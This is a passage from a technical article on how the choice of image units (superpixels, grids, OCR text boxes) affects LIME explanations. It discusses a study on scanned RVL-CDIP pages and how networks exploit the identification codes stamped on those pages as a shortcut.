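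They propose showing the sets themselves. In their graphs, each starting point is one sufficient set, and each step down removes a patch and gives the new confidence. In a study, 100 participants chose which of two partly covered pictures the network would score higher. Participants were right significantly more often with the graphs than with either of two kinds of heat map. The task suited the graphs, which list the network's confidence for partly covered pictures, but it also tested something that a map of single coefficients cannot show when cues repeat.

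Networks differ in how often this matters. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) calls a network "compositional" if it combines many parts of an image and "disjunctive" if it can rely on any one of several parts. Networks were less compositional with batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, than with layer normalization, which is common in transformers. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network became more disjunctive. Two classifiers can therefore get similar LIME maps for the same photograph but react quite differently when someone covers part of it.

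### A small cue inside a large unit

LIME's coefficient for a region that contains an entire cue reflects the cue's full effect, however large the region is, as with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector. The common claim that a large region dilutes a small cue is therefore only partly true of the coefficients. However, the explanation doesn't show where in the region the cue is. If a stamp and the paragraph around it form one region, the user sees an important paragraph and has no reason to suspect the stamp.

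The coefficient of a region that contains an important cue shrinks if the rest of the region counts against the class. If a stamp raises the score by 0.5 and a paragraph in the same region lowers it by 0.4, the region's coefficient is 0.1, assuming the effects add. The coefficient also looks smaller if the software divides scores by area, as some explanation tools do. A cue that adds 0.6 to the score is shown as 0.002 per pixel in a region of 300 pixels but 0.0001 in a region of 6,000, so it appears twenty times fainter on a heat map. A high R² does not rule out oversized regions, because a surrogate can fit perfectly even when its only important region is far too large.

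### Properties that no unit contains

Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME still returns coefficients that can look reasonable. Suppose the score is the share of the picture that has a sepia tint. Hiding a region of a fully tinted picture with grey lowers the score by that region's share of the area, so ten equal regions each get a coefficient of 0.1. The surrogate fits perfectly, but the explanation identifies ten regions rather than the tint. If the regions were unequal, the largest would rank first. If hidden regions are instead filled with their own mean colour, the tint survives in every copy and all the coefficients are zero.

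Loudness can behave like the tint of a photograph, with every segment of a recording contributing a little. Tempo is more like a cue that repeats. If a classifier can recognise the tempo from any one of ten segments, each segment gets a coefficient close to zero, and the explanation makes it look as if nothing in the recording matters. Word order doesn't correspond to any single unit either. Like pitch and background noise in speech, these properties are better tested by changing them throughout the input, for example by converting a photograph to greyscale or speeding up a recording.

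### Text boxes, grids and superpixels on scanned pages

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, from September 2026, compares nine ways of dividing scanned pages for LIME. The pages come from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies and are sorted into 16 categories. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and often confuse the network.

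Two of the nine methods are the superpixel algorithms quickshift and SLIC. The other seven take the layout of a page into account or at least ignore its texture. One uses text boxes found by optical character recognition (OCR) as units. Another is a plain four-by-four grid. The remaining five keep the text boxes whole and divide the rest of the page with a grid, which ranges from a single cell to 30 by 10 cells.

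LIME blacked out each region with probability 0.5 and fitted an unpenalised linear surrogate to between 100 and 8,000 masked copies. To measure consistency, the researchers repeated each explanation with new masks and computed the rank correlation between the coefficients, where 1 means the same order every time. They also reported R² and insertion and deletion scores.

| Units | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
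|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
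| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These figures are from the paper's table. Its text swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC and gives the plain grid 0.389 instead of 0.126. The text suggests that the grid's value is high because coarse cells mix evidence with background, but this explanation is largely unnecessary given the correct figure.

Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores by a wide margin. Part of their advantage may come from the background, which this scheme seems to leave white in every perturbed copy, since the version that treats the background as a unit is listed separately. With superpixels and grids, about half of the paper also turns black. If so, the insertion test starts from a black page for superpixels and grids but from a white page with black boxes for text boxes, and the scores aren't directly comparable.

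Adding the background as a single unit lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. The explanation appears worse than a random order, which should score about the same on both tests. If the tests measure progress by area, one unit that covers most of the page could distort both scores. Adding the background changed the scores more than replacing text boxes with SLIC regions did.

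Quickshift's deletion score looks good, but its insertion score is almost the same. The network probably loses confidence as soon as scattered black patches appear, whichever patches they are. Quickshift also has a higher R² than SLIC, although its explanations are less stable and do worse on insertion. This may be because extra coefficients inflate R². The same effect may explain why R² rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid around the text boxes gets finer, while the other results get worse.

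### Fewer units or more meaningful ones

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* attributes the better results mainly to units that follow a document's structure. This is hard to reconcile with the plain grid, which has the highest consistency of all, 0.975, even though its cells cut through words, lines and tables. With text boxes, consistency falls steadily as the surrounding grid gets finer, and from 10 by 10 onwards it is below SLIC's, although the boxes stay the same. The paper also reports that pages with more units generally had less stable explanations, and it acknowledges that having fewer units helps.

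The number of regions matters so much because splitting an effect among more of them makes each coefficient smaller relative to its error. Suppose all regions contribute equally to a total effect of 0.8, and the surrogate's predictions are typically off by 0.2. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of each coefficient is about $2\times0.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.013, and depends little on the number of regions. With 16 regions, each coefficient is 0.05, four times the error. With 320 regions, each is 0.0025, a fifth of the error, so chance determines most of the order. Restoring the original ratio would take 400 times as many copies, because the number needed grows with the square of the number of regions. This is much slower growth than the seventh power in Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee, but 400,000 queries per page is still impractical.

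The consistency measure adds to the effect because it counts every region. A fine grid creates many blank cells with coefficients near zero, and their ranks change from run to run even if the few important regions stay at the top. The correlation for the top ten regions would matter more to most users.

The proximity weights are a less likely cause. The study combined Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 1, and a similar combination had made LIME fail in experiments by Tan and colleagues. But the study's formula uses the distance, not its square, so about 95% of the weights lie within a factor of two of the typical weight, whatever the number of regions. If the code squared the distance, a few copies would dominate the fit on any finely divided page, and SLIC would probably not have reached 0.792.

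Stability alone is a poor reason to choose large units. Two halves of a page would get nearly the same coefficients in every run, but the user would learn almost nothing from them. The shape of the units affects what an explanation finds. The text boxes scored better than the more stable grid on both insertion and deletion, and in Pihlgren and Främling's tests on photographs, SLIC's regions scored better than the same number of square cells. The study does not report results on the scanned pages for SLIC with 16 regions or for a grid with as many cells as there are text boxes, either of which would show how much of the difference comes from shape.

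The fill matters as well. In *Inpainting Insights*, agreement between runs differed from one fill to another even though the regions stayed the same.

### The identification codes

Most RVL-CDIP pages are stamped with an identification code for the court case. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, so a network can use the code as a shortcut. The document study checked 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. LIME with SLIC ranked it among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71.

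The researchers conclude that SLIC's coarse regions reduce the small code's importance by absorbing it into the background, but a region that contained the whole code would keep the code's full effect unless the background counted against the class. For at least some pages, a better explanation is that SLIC splits the code. In one of the published examples, the code lies across several regions. If a code were split across five regions and the network needed all of it, each region would get only a sixteenth of the code's effect. Having many regions also makes small coefficients hard to rank. And since half of the page is black in a typical SLIC copy, the network may not be able to use the code at all. The schemes that combine whole text boxes with a grid could help to separate these causes, but the study gives no code rankings for them.

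The comparison is also biased toward text boxes. The researchers checked SLIC only on pages where text boxes had ranked the code first, so they could not find pages where only SLIC detected it. They do not report erasing the code on the 15 pages to see whether the prediction changed, which would have taken one query per page.

There is good independent evidence that networks use the codes. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, reported that 25% to 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features, and that codes of particular styles appeared in particular places. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found codes on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. A classifier given only information about the codes chose the right one of 16 categories 69% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

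Larson and Leach also painted the codes white on all test pages. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.7%, and other image networks trained on the collection lost between 3.1 and 4.8 points. Most models that had never seen the collection became slightly more accurate on the same pages, so painting over the codes had not made the pages harder to classify. The trained networks relied on the codes most where the page content helped least. On 3,553 pages that reviewers found mislabelled beyond correction, ambiguous or doubtful, image networks lost 11.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 on the rest.

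These results make it plausible that the text boxes revealed a real shortcut on many of the 15 pages, but they don't confirm it for any single page. A text box also gives the whole code one coefficient, which doesn't show whether the network used the code's position on the page, its digits or both. Both vary by category, and about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

### Choosing and checking the units

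Units designed for the data are the most obvious remedy, as loudness-based segments were for coughs. They depend on the tool that finds them. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024), in *DocXplain*, avoided OCR because it may fail on handwriting. Their method, which is related to LIME but has no surrogate, finds units with basic image processing:

1. Convert the page to pure black and white.
2. Thicken the dark marks until neighbouring ones merge into blobs, and treat each blob as a unit.
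3. Repeat this with three settings, which give words, lines of text, and blocks or columns.
4. Divide the white background with a grid, and large tables or figures with SLIC.
5. Hide one unit at a time and record how far the classifier's confidence falls.
6. Divide each fall by the unit's area and add the three maps together.

DocXplain uses units of three sizes because nobody knows in advance whether a network responded to a word, a line or a block. It did as well as or better than nine other methods, including LIME with SLIC regions, on ten networks and two document collections. The test may have favoured it, since one of the main measures swaps black and white pixels, much as DocXplain does when it hides a unit. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the units from that of hiding them one at a time.

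Hiding one unit at a time works well for split cues, because removing any necessary part has the same effect as removing the whole cue. It fails completely for repeated cues, because another copy always remains. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests on photographs, hiding one region at a time scored 13.3 points and showing one at a time scored 14.9. Both did better than LIME with 50 random masks, which takes about as many queries, but much worse than LIME with 400 masks.

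Larger units can reveal a repeated cue if the user sees each level separately. Suppose hiding a line of ten equal words lowers the score by 0.8. If one word is responsible, hiding that word alone also lowers the score by 0.8. If any one of the ten is enough, hiding a single word has no effect. Saifullah and colleagues add the levels together, which obscures this difference. With 400 pixels per word, the decisive word in the first case gets 0.0022 per pixel and the other nine get 0.0002. In the second case, all ten useful words get 0.0002, the same as the irrelevant words in the first.

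LIME can run at two levels, as DSEG-LIME does with objects and their parts. In text, if a line's coefficient is much larger than the sum of its words' coefficients, the words probably either depend on one another or can replace one another, and hiding a single word will show which. The check doesn't work for pairs of words, because their two coefficients add up to the line's coefficient in both cases. The extra level also requires more queries, but only a few if it has few units.

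Splitting a cue across regions or repeating it in several lowers R², so reporting R² helps readers detect these problems. It does not help them detect a cue merged into a large region or a tint spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed using the fit to choose between types of surrogate. For example, a decision tree could represent "any one of these three regions", which a linear model cannot. However, no surrogate can recover a property that the units leave out.

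Users can also define the units themselves, but Sokol and Flach point out that this does not scale because it needs a person for every image. The user also has to suspect a cue before drawing a box around it. An automatic explanation of a few pages can suggest a cue, and software can then mark it. Larson and Leach labelled the codes by hand on 11,200 pages and trained an object detector on 8,000 of them. On pages it had not seen, the detector found 96.8% of the codes, and 97.5% of the regions it marked were codes. They used it to erase the codes from the remaining 388,800 pages, which let them measure the shortcut's effect on the whole test set.
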